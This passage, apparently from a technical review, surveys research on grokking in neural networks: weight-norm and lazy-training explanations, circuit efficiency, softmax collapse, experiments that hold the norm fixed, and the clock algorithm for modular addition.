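If a large starting norm causes the delay, increasing it should produce grokking on data where grokking doesn't normally occur. Liu and colleagues first tested this by training a student network on examples to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with fixed random weights. A student whose weights started at half the standard size (α = 0.5) generalized as it fitted the examples. A student whose weights started at twice the standard size (α = 2) fitted the examples first, and its test loss fell later under weight decay.

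The next test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The group's first paper had already reported grokking on MNIST and mapped the same four phases as in the toy model. For *Omnigrok*, the researchers started a layered network with enlarged weights and trained it on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images. The network fitted those images early and improved on the test images much later.

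They produced delays on two more kinds of data:

- **Film reviews.** The network had to decide whether reviews from the website IMDb were positive or negative. Its starting weights were six times the standard size.
- **Molecules.** The QM9 collection contains small organic molecules and their calculated properties. The network had to predict a property from a molecule's structure. It started at α = 3 and trained without weight decay.

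In the molecule experiment, γ = 0, so the formula predicts an infinite delay. Something other than weight decay must therefore have caused the late generalization, as in OpenAI's run on division modulo 97. Training itself can favour some solutions over others, but the formula treats weight decay as the only such influence. The experiment is thus better evidence that large starting weights are linked to delayed generalization than that weight decay ends the delay.

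The starting weights in these experiments are extremely large. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, α = 6 makes the initial outputs 216 times as large as usual, and α = 9 makes them 729 times as large. The α needed to induce grokking also depends on the loss. The main MNIST experiment used squared error, and repeating it with cross-entropy required α = 100.

Liu and colleagues describe grokking on the three realistic datasets as "relatively weak" and their setup as slightly non-standard. The experiments show that grokking can occur outside arithmetic, but they don't suggest that it is common there, because people who train image classifiers normally use more data and much smaller initial weights.

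### Removing grokking from modular addition

Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they tried to remove the delay from a task that shows grokking at ordinary settings. They trained a transformer on modular addition and rescaled its weights after every step to keep the norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

This is stronger evidence than the induced delays because the researchers changed the norm directly. It also suggests why arithmetic groks without special treatment. The transformer's standard starting norm is apparently already too large for this task, while on MNIST the researchers had to enlarge the weights to get a clear delay.

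The size of the change is surprising, though. If 0.8 marks the edge of the Goldilocks zone, the norm has to fall by only a fifth. With a learning rate of 0.001 and γ = 1, the usual settings in OpenAI's runs with weight decay, the formula gives a delay of about 220 steps. Transformers on modular addition often take thousands. One reason for the difference is that the norm doesn't start falling at once. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that memorization first raises it, so the later decline begins from a higher point. Holding the norm fixed prevents this rise as well as the need for a decline. (Their main experiment, in which networks generalized at every norm they tested but later at higher ones, belongs with the later tests in the next section.)

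The day after the paper appeared, Hobbhahn (2022) wrote in *Paper+Summary* that the finding was very important, but doubted that fixing the weight norm could be enough for every task, which seemed "too simple to be true". Michaud agreed in a reply, and added that he would be surprised if speeding up modular arithmetic this way had much relevance to training large language models.

### Weight norm and representation together

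The MIT group now had two explanations of the delay, the slow ordering of the embeddings and the slow shrinking of the weights. Liu and colleagues combine them in a picture with two axes, the weight norm and "representation messiness", or how far the embeddings are from an orderly arrangement.

The two are linked because an orderly representation needs smaller weights to fit the same data. In the toy addition model, suppose the ten embeddings are single numbers between −1 and 1. If they are evenly spaced, pairs with the same answer have the same sum, so the decoder receives only 19 different values, 0.22 apart. If the embeddings are random, the 55 pairs have 55 different sums in the same range, and the closest two are typically only about a thousandth apart. Those two usually have different answers, so the decoder's output has to change steeply between them, which requires larger weights.

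A decoder needs large weights to give very different outputs for nearby inputs. If it has two weight matrices, W_1 and W_2, with a ReLU layer in between, its outputs for two inputs can differ by at most ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖ times the distance between those inputs. If two inputs with different answers move half as far apart, the smallest ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖ that can still separate them doubles. A decoder can therefore memorize the answers for messy embeddings if its weights are large, but with small weights it can fit the data only if the embeddings are orderly.

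Liu and colleagues plot grokking as a path from point A to point E on a plane whose axes are the weight norm and the messiness of the embeddings. At A, the weights are large and the embeddings are random. The network first fits the training data with messy embeddings, and weight decay then reduces the norm. Eventually the weights are too small to fit the data unless the embeddings become more orderly, so the norm can keep falling without raising the training loss only if they do. By E, the network has a small norm, a good representation and high test accuracy.

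In this account, the weights shrink slowly, and their shrinking gradually produces structure. This explanation also fills a gap in the first theory, which assumes that the embeddings attract one another and gives weight decay no role. In Muşat's later theory, which makes this idea more precise, the embeddings move so as to keep the weights small.

The combined account also explains why grokking is dramatic for arithmetic and weak for images. Two pictures of a 7 usually have many dark pixels in common, so the raw input is already a fairly good representation. A network that has overfitted 1,000 digits can still recognize many new ones, and shrinking its weights only improves on that. In modular addition, the symbols for 6 and 7 are initially unrelated to each other or to their sum. The network has almost no basis for answering an unseen pair until the embeddings become orderly, so test accuracy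 can rise from about 1% to 100% when they do. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the dramatic form of grokking to representation learning.

If that is right, an arithmetic network given a good representation from the start should show no such jump. Xu and colleagues found no jump when they encoded the numbers as positions on circles.

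## Does the weight norm cause the delay?

The weight-norm explanation combines several claims: an overfitted network can't generalize until its norm falls, the fall precedes and leads to better features, and changing the norm by hand changes the delay. Researchers have tested these claims separately since 2023, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### Grokking while the norm rises

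Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and squared error with no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose during training, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm. OpenAI's run on division had already shown that it doesn't require weight decay.

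Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a change from lazy to rich training. Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w for the input x, and let w₀ be its starting weights. In lazy training, the weights move so little that

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The vector ∇f(w₀, x) describes how a small change in each weight affects the output. These effects act as the network's features. In lazy training, the features stay as they were at the start, so the network behaves like the kernel method that Mohamadi and colleagues analysed. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.

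Training is lazy when a small change in the weights produces a large change in the output, because the network can then fit its training data before its features change. Large starting weights cause this, but so does multiplying the output by a large constant. In a network with two layers of weights, the output grows with the square of the weights' scale, so doubling the starting weights should have about the same effect as multiplying the output by four. Kumar and colleagues found roughly this relationship on a small regression task.

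They then returned to the MIT experiments on handwritten digits and on student and teacher networks. When they kept the enlarged starting weights and reduced only the output multiplier, the delay disappeared. Changing the multiplier also removed or lengthened grokking in a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Large starting weights therefore seem to delay generalization by making training lazy, and they cause no delay if something else prevents lazy training.

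Besides lazy training, grokking requires starting features that suit the task badly and an intermediate amount of data. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task where each input is a list of D numbers and the correct output is half the square of one weighted sum of them. Learning this function takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but can take on the order of D with learned features. If D is 100, that is 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. When the amount of data is between these two, the network first fits it with a mostly linear function, which makes the test loss rise. The test loss falls only when the weights turn towards the direction that defines the weighted sum.

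In another experiment, they varied how hard the labels were to learn from the network's starting features. With the easiest labels, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th easiest, the network grokked, and with the 100th easiest, it never generalized.

This theory explains more cases than the weight-norm account, but it doesn't predict how long the change takes or exactly how much data it needs. Kumar and colleagues also don't rule out weight decay as a cause where it is present, and suggest that it may push a network out of lazy training sooner.

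### Other penalties and other models

Weight decay favours weights with a small sum of squares, but a training rule can favour other kinds of simplicity. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tried two alternatives on a ReLU network learning addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table. One penalized the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours many zero weights. The other penalized the nuclear norm, the sum of a weight matrix's singular values, which favours matrices built from a few patterns.

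Both penalties produced grokking. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm (the ℓ2 norm) rose even as the network generalized. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms can move in opposite directions. If a pair of weights changes from (2, 2) to (3.5, 0), the ℓ1 norm falls from 4 to 3.5, while the ℓ2 norm rises from about 2.8 to 3.5.

Notsawo and colleagues also proved a general law for the delay. With learning rate η and penalty strength β,

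delay ∝ 1/(ηβ)

Their theorem assumes a weak penalty and a starting point from which gradient descent can fit the data without moving far. As in Boursier and colleagues' account of weight decay, the network first fits the data and then drifts slowly, here to a solution with a lower penalty. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), and it leads to generalization only if low-penalty solutions generalize well.

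For weight decay, β is γ, and the law gives the 1/γ dependence that the MIT group measured. The same dependence holds for other penalties, so the MIT measurement doesn't show that the ℓ2 norm in particular causes the delay.

The choice of penalty does affect the result. Notsawo and colleagues also trained a linear model to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. Weight decay caused an abrupt late change in the test error, but the model still didn't recover the right list, whereas it did with the ℓ1 penalty. With more layers, gradient descent favoured lists with mostly zeros even without an explicit penalty.

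Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in models that aren't neural networks. One was a Gaussian process, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. When they fitted a Gaussian process to a sine wave, training adjusted only two settings of the similarity function, so they could plot the whole loss surface. The model grokked from only one of three starting points, where it already fitted the data but was needlessly complex. They saw no clear spherical zone like the one in the MIT account.

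Miller and colleagues' linear regression example needed very particular conditions to grok: two training points, one useful input and three misleading ones, and a starting weight of nearly zero on the useful input. When they removed the complexity penalty from this model, or from their Gaussian process classifiers, grokking disappeared. Some pressure towards simplicity therefore seems necessary in those models, although Kumar's network grokked without an explicit penalty.

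### Efficient circuits and a falling norm

Even when the weight norm falls during grokking, the fall could be a consequence of generalization, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They define a "circuit" as a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and they call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits from a smaller weight norm.

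In their account, a network can fit its training data with a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one. The memorizing circuit forms quickly, and the generalizing circuit forms slowly but is more efficient. Larger logits reduce the training loss, but weight decay penalizes large weights, so once both circuits exist, gradient descent strengthens the generalizing circuit and weakens the memorizing one. Test accuracy then rises, and the total weight norm falls because the network no longer relies on the less efficient circuit.

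Varma and colleagues first showed that these ingredients are sufficient to produce grokking in a simulation. It used two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, and only the tables' strengths could change. When they made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When they let both tables grow equally fast, the delay disappeared.

They then measured efficiency in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits. Generalizing networks needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set. Memorization should therefore be more efficient for small training sets, and the two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical size.

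This led to two predictions, which Varma and colleagues confirmed:

- **Ungrokking.** They took a network that had learned the whole table and continued training it on a small part of the table. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero. The critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, they expected some networks to settle on a mixture of both circuits. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy after a delay. One reached 83%.

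Ungrokking shows that weight decay doesn't always lead to generalization. It also suggests that no fixed range of norms guarantees generalization, because the lowest-norm solution depends on the training set. The MIT account can accommodate this, since its reduced losses also depend on the training set, but it didn't predict it.

The evidence on the order of events is less direct. The network simulation shows that an efficient circuit can make the norm fall, but not that it does so in every trained network. Varma and colleagues agree that enlarged weights can cause the delay on images by slowing the generalizing circuit, but they expect that something else slows it in arithmetic, though they don't know what. They acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent also tends toward efficient circuits without it, but more weakly.

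Lyu and colleagues describe a case where the norm does fall first. In their theorem, discussed in the previous section, very large weights shrink until they have to change direction. Before that point, training is lazy, and the network behaves like the classifier with the largest margin that its starting features allow. The margin is the distance between the training examples and the border separating the two classes. Once the weights start to change direction, the network moves towards a large margin relative to its weight norm.

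The second preference doesn't always produce a better network. Lyu and colleagues tested it on linear classifiers that build each coefficient from two layers of weights, so that small weights favour solutions using only a few inputs. When three inputs determined the answer, the classifier grokked. When the best solution used many inputs, the classifier began with perfect test accuracy and later lost much of it. They call this "misgrokking". A falling norm can therefore cause an abrupt change in what the network computes, but whether test accuracy rises or falls depends on the task.

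Weight decay also affected how abruptly test accuracy rose. A ReLU network trained on modular addition without weight decay still generalized perfectly in the end, but its accuracy improved gradually.

### When rounding errors stop training

Some networks without weight decay never generalize, which has made weight decay look essential. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives a different reason for these failures. With cross-entropy, the network converts its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

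probability of answer i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

After the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by making the logits larger. The probability of the right answer then approaches 1, and on a computer it eventually rounds to exactly 1. When this happens for an example, its loss and gradient are both zero, so it no longer contributes to learning. The paper calls this softmax collapse.

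In standard 32-bit arithmetic, rounding removes a single rival answer from the sum when its logit is about 17 below the highest one, compared with about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. Switching the softmax to 64 bits delayed the collapse and allowed test accuracy to improve further. Another fix was StableMax, a replacement for softmax that avoids very large exponentials. With StableMax, networks grokked on several common tasks without regularization.

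Some earlier experiments may therefore have needed weight decay partly because it kept the logits small enough for the computer to represent the remaining error. This doesn't explain why generalization is slow, but it makes failures to generalize without weight decay weaker evidence for the weight-norm theory.

### Holding the norm at a chosen value

The most direct test is to set the norm by hand. The MIT group did this at one value, 0.8 times the starting norm, and the delay almost vanished. Truong and colleagues tested a range of values in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026).

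Networks were first trained freely on modular addition. For p = 59 and a weight decay of 1, the norm when test accuracy reached 90% was between 54.8 and 56.4 for training fractions from 30% to 65%. With stronger weight decay, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalization sevenfold but this norm by less than 1%. This stability appears to support a critical norm, but the value isn't a fixed property of the task, because it rose with the modulus and fell with stronger weight decay, from 63 at γ = 0.3 to 49 at γ = 3.

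The researchers then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its natural value, the norm at which an unconstrained network generalized. The optimizer could still change how the norm was divided among the layers. The table gives the median results for 16 random starts at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Multiple ρ | Held norm | Steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
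| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

Networks generalized at every norm in the table, although a few runs at the highest norm had not finished after 30,000 steps. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.25, the time followed

T ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

so each 15% increase roughly tripled it. Four moduli from 41 to 71 had nearly the same exponent.

The simple MIT formula predicts that a network held above the critical norm would never generalize. One could widen the Goldilocks zone to include all these norms, but entering it would then no longer explain when the network generalizes. The experiment fits the circuit account better in this respect, because a network can shift weight from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing one while its total norm stays the same.

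Rescaling the weights a single time had little effect because the norm drifted back. The time to generalization changed by only a factor of 1.2 across the tested values. Starting with small weights didn't help either, for the same reason. Only holding the norm fixed for many steps made a large difference, at least with AdamW and this strength of weight decay.

The high-norm results are more informative than the low-norm ones. Holding the norm low sped up generalization about as much as stronger weight decay did, so the low-norm results can't distinguish the effect of the norm from that of weight decay. But none of the weight decay settings the researchers tried produced the high-norm networks that generalized slowly.

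One possible objection is that repeated rescaling causes the delay by disturbing training. In a follow-up, Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained each network freely for 800 steps, made four copies of its exact state, and continued each copy under a different rule. The median further steps to generalization were:

| Rule after step 800 | p = 59 | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
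| Norm held 13% lower | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Norm free to fall | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm held 15% higher | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The last two rules use the same repeated rescaling and differ only in the norm they hold. The higher norm made generalization 3.36 times slower for p = 59 and 3.27 times slower for p = 97, so the effect comes from the value of the norm, not from the rescaling.

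The second and third rows also show that letting the norm fall naturally shortened the remaining delay by 41% for p = 59 and by 70% for p = 97. A falling norm is thus not necessary for grokking, but it can speed it up considerably.

### The scale of the logits

Rescaling the weights also changes the size of the logits. Truong's network has three weight matrices, one after another, so raising all the weights by 15% should multiply the logits by roughly 1.15³, a 52% increase. The increase measured when the networks generalized was 44%.

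With cross-entropy, larger logits shrink the remaining gradient. Suppose the right answer's logit leads its only serious rival by 5. The wrong answer then has a probability of 0.67%, and this error produces the gradient. If all the logits grow by half, the lead becomes 7.5 and the error falls to 0.055%, about a twelfth of what it was. In the extreme case, called softmax collapse, the error rounds to zero.

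Truong separated the effect of logit size from that of the weight norm by dividing the logits by a fixed temperature τ before computing the loss. Raising τ shrinks the logits without changing the weight norm. For p = 59, holding the norm 15% above its natural value raised the time to generalization from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. At that higher norm, a temperature of 1.7 reduced the time to 3,450 steps. Matching the logits to their original size removed 83% of the added delay for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97.

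Changing the temperature hardly affected the time needed to fit the training data, so it didn't simply speed up all of training. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the size of the logits explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to generalization, and the norm added only 1–2 percentage points. This comparison is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment, because Truong measured the logits at the moment of generalization, while the temperature experiment changed them directly.

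Dividing the logits by a temperature is the same as reducing Kumar's output multiplier, so the two explanations overlap. Kumar and colleagues say smaller outputs make training less lazy, and Truong says they preserve the error that drives learning. The temperature experiment supports both explanations and doesn't distinguish between them.

The softmax explanation doesn't cover squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs. Raising the norm by 15% still slowed generalization by a factor of 1.9 for p = 59 and 1.7 for p = 97, even though the logits barely changed. Truong doesn't identify the cause. This matters for the MIT claim because the main experiment on handwritten digits used squared error.

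### Limits of the clamping studies

The follow-up also casts doubt on the first study's results at the highest norms. When Truong held the norm at 1.25 times its natural value using 32-bit arithmetic, the network generalized after about 25,000 steps, but 31% of the training examples showed softmax collapse. With 64-bit arithmetic, the network still hadn't generalized after 60,000 steps. Rounding errors may explain why the delay grew less steeply at the highest norms in the first study.

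The result also depends on the architecture. Many transformers use layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard spread, so enlarging the weights before it has little effect on its output. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at generalization varied by 15–17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm, stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm slowed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

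Removing LayerNorm brought back the strong effect. A norm 15% above its natural value then raised the median time from 6,608 to 73,966 steps, an elevenfold increase. The same percentage change in the norm can therefore have very different effects in different networks, even on the same task.

The result also changed on sparse parity, a task where a few bits hidden among many determine a yes-or-no answer. There, the norm at generalization depended on the amount of data, and weaker weight decay could reproduce the delays seen when the norm was held high. The researchers suggest that sparse parity has many good solutions with different norms, while modular addition has few, but they haven't tested this.

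One small group in Hanoi did this work. Truong led the first study and wrote the second alone, and both used small networks. The direct interventions and matched starting states make the evidence stronger than earlier correlations, but one group's results on so few tasks aren't enough to establish a general law.

### Counting linear pieces instead

The MIT group had begun to move away from the weight norm much earlier. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) argue that a network first finds a complex solution that fits its data and then compresses it into a simpler one. They consider the weight norm a poor measure of this complexity. For example, a deep network without nonlinear functions can only compute a linear function, however large its weights are.

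Their alternative counts the linear pieces of the function that the network computes. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear rule in each. To extend the idea to smooth networks, the researchers defined a "linear mapping number":

1. Take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line.
2. Measure how well a straight line describes each output along the way, using r², the squared correlation between output and position. The average over the outputs is 1 if all of them change linearly.
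3. Repeat this for every pair of inputs and arrange the results in a matrix.
4. Take the absolute values of the matrix's eigenvalues and divide them by their sum to get shares q_i.
5. Compute the linear mapping number as 2^S, where S = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

The result is 1 for a linear function and 3 if the inputs fall into three equal groups, with perfectly linear behaviour within each group and none between groups.

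Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, reorderings of four objects and a bitwise operation on five-digit binary numbers. They measured the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output. It fell steadily after the networks fit the training data and before they generalized, roughly in line with the test loss. The weight norm had a more complicated relationship with the test loss.

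On the bitwise task, the number also changed after generalization, with turning points at 20 and 15. The researchers suggest that the network moved between treating the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) separately, which would require four cases for each of the five digits (5 × 4 = 20), and treating them alike, which would require three (5 × 3 = 15).

The linear mapping number describes the change in the function better than the weight norm does, but the evidence that compression causes generalization is only correlational. The researchers didn't control the number directly, and they kept weight decay on throughout. A low number also doesn't guarantee generalization, because an untrained network is nearly linear and so has a low number too. The measure is most useful for comparing networks that already fit the same data.

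### Error that remains after fitting

Pracher and colleagues argue that weight decay helps cause the delay, but their explanation doesn't involve a critical norm. Their spectral theory, published in September 2026, covers networks that are trained with squared error and whose output is multiplied by c^D when all the weights are multiplied by c. The theory divides the correct outputs into separate patterns. For each pattern, a number κ measures how strongly small changes in the weights can move the output along that pattern.

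While the features are fixed, weight decay leaves part of each pattern unlearned. With γ measured in units that match the scaling of the loss, the unlearned fraction is

Dγ / (κ + Dγ)

If D = 2 and γ = 0.01, a pattern with κ = 1 has about 2% of its size left as error, while a pattern with κ = 0.02 has 50% left. The network can already predict every training answer correctly, because the right answer only has to score highest. But proportionally more error remains in the patterns that the current features express poorly.

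This error continues to change the features. For a two-layer ReLU network and a single wave pattern in modular addition, the theory gives approximately

dκ/dt = 2γ(ay/(κ + 2γ) − κ)

Here y is the size of the pattern in the correct outputs, and a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the matching feature. The first term in the brackets makes the feature grow, and the second makes it shrink. When γ is small, halving it roughly halves the speed of the whole process, which gives the 1/(ηγ) timescale. When γ is too large, the feature stops growing before it is strong enough to give correct answers on unseen pairs.

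In a network trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the features kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. This supports the idea that feature learning continues after fitting. The simplified equation is less certain because it treats one wave at a time and assumes that a is positive and constant. The researchers also fitted their predicted borders to the observed training outcomes, so the comparison tests the shape of the borders but not the size of κ.

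The theory also can't explain Kumar's network, which grokked without weight decay. The features in that network changed slowly because the scale of the output was large relative to the changes in the weights.

### The form of the claim that survives

Networks can generalize while their weight norm rises or is held fixed, so waiting for the norm to fall to a critical value cannot explain the delay in general. But there is good evidence that in networks without normalization layers, a larger weight scale can keep the features from changing quickly, and that weight decay can shorten the delay by reducing that scale.

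This narrower claim is consistent with most of the MIT group's experiments, but the norm is only one factor that affects how fast a network learns features. Changing the output scale can have the same effect without changing the weights, and under cross-entropy loss, the output scale accounts for most of the measured effect of the norm.

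## The clock algorithm for modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition tend to place their numbers on circles, but this arrangement alone doesn't compute a sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues, none of whom was at MIT, worked out how a small transformer uses its circles to add. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the clock algorithm.

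### Numbers on a circle

A circular embedding gives each number a two coordinates:

E_a = (cos w_k a, sin w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/p

The integer k is the frequency. Going from a to a + 1 turns the point through the angle w_k, which is k/p of a full turn. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1, so consecutive hours are 30° apart. With k = 5 they are 150° apart, and the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7.

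When p = 12, some frequencies put different numbers at the same point on the circle. With k = 4, each step is 120°, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 all land together. This never happens when p is prime. Two different numbers a and b share a point only if p divides k(a − b), and a prime divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. Both k and a − b are nonzero and smaller than p in size, so p divides neither. Every k from 1 to p − 1 therefore gives each number its own point. The frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different circles, or 56 for p = 113.

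This would explain the pattern in OpenAI's plot, where repeatedly adding 8 traced a path through the numbers. Modulo 97, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle with frequency 12.

No frequency suits the full addition table better than another. If every number is multiplied by the same nonzero k, all the sums remain correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b). They also remain correct if both numbers being added shift by the same amount and the answer shifts by twice as much. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, counted 12,656 such relabellings for p = 113.

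### Adding the angles

For one frequency, the clock algorithm has three steps.

1. Embed a and b as points on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates and combine the products. With E_a = (x_a, y_a) and E_b = (x_b, y_b), the angle-addition identities become:

   cos w_k(a + b) = x_a · x_b − y_a · y_b

   sin w_k(a + b) = y_a · x_b + x_a · y_b

3. Score each candidate answer c by

   cos w_k(a + b) · cos w_k c + sin w_k(a + b) · sin w_k c = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

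The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. It depends on a and b only through their sum, so the logits are independent of a − b.

To compute 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, the algorithm places 10 at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, the position of 1. Candidate 1 scores 0.87² + 0.5² = 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, are 30° away and score 0.87, while 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

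The second step multiplies one input by the other, and attention helps with this. The third step needs only fixed weights, cos w_k c and sin w_k c, so an output layer can do it.

Multiplication also avoids the problem that made the MIT effective theory fail. When p = 12, the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 4) have embedding sums of different lengths, but their products are the same point, (−1, 0). In the terms Liu and colleagues used for groups, each number a acts as a 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by w_k a. Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, so every correct modular sum forms one of Liu and colleagues' generalized parallelograms.

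### Why networks use several circles

One circle is enough in principle, but when p is large, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. With p = 59, the neighbours are 6.1° away and score 0.9943, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding the scores from several circles helps because each frequency puts different numbers next to the right answer. The table shows the results of the clock formula for the three frequencies that Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks.

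| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Highest wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0.9943 | 0.0057 |
| 17 and 3 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 17, 3 and 44 | 3 | 1.94 | 1.06 |

With frequency 17, the wrong answers that score highest are those off by 7. Frequency 3 places those answers 21 steps from the right one, more than a third of the way around the circle, so they score low. The three cosines peak together only at the right answer.

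The larger margin allows smaller weights. For the right answer's logit to exceed every other logit by 5, a network with one circle would have to multiply its scores by about 880, while a network with all three circles would need a factor of only 4.7. Weight decay should therefore favour several circles over one.

The number of circles needed grows slowly with the modulus p. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) derives that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a margin that also grows like log p. Its experiments produced single-frequency networks only rarely and at extreme training settings.

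The starting weights seem to determine which frequencies a network uses. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on the complete table for p = 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For neurons that square their inputs and start with small weights, He and colleagues proved that one frequency grows exponentially faster than the rest. It is the one that starts out large and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already nearly in step.

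This may also explain why training enlarged the particular directions that held the final circle in Liu and colleagues' transformer. If the same competition takes place in a transformer, those directions began with an advantage.

### How Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm

Neel Nanda posted a first account, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in August 2022, and the full paper followed in January 2023. The main network was a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, and generalized after about 10,000 steps.

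The researchers first applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of values as a sum of waves, to the network's embeddings. Unstructured embeddings would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The network's embeddings contained only six in noticeable amounts, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five, which the researchers called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

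They then worked backwards from the logits. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, as the third step of the algorithm requires. These weights combine the neurons' outputs into ten signals. If the network uses the clock algorithm, the signals should be cos w_k(a + b) and sin w_k(a + b), and these functions accounted for 93–98% of their variation. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w_k(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

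The multiplication in the second step is harder to locate. One attention head multiplied waves of frequency 35, and another multiplied waves of frequency 52. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger. The ReLU layer must therefore have produced most of the products for the remaining three frequencies, which is relevant to later doubts about whether trained networks compute a clock.

Patterns in the weights could be a by-product, so the researchers also changed the network's internal signals and measured the effect:

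- Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably.
- Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
- Removing the ten signals from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing gives.

The increases are the stronger evidence. The 70% improvement is tiny in absolute terms, because the loss was already close to zero.

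Four more networks, trained from different random starts, each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. The researchers also varied the modulus, the training fraction and the number of layers, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that generalized with weight decay. For a network trained on 80% of the table, however, the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variation in the logits. Nanda later wrote that the team did not fully understand some details of even the main network.

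Riemenschneider and Frank have since trained 100 similar transformers on arithmetic tasks, most of them including modular addition, with each number written in two separate vocabularies. Removing the chosen frequencies cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every network. Such tests show that a network depends on its circles, but they can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, which uses the same circles differently.

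### Three stages of training

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while test accuracy stays flat:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the clock improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed. It shows how well the network could do by memorization alone.

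The two measures divide training into three stages.

| Stage | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

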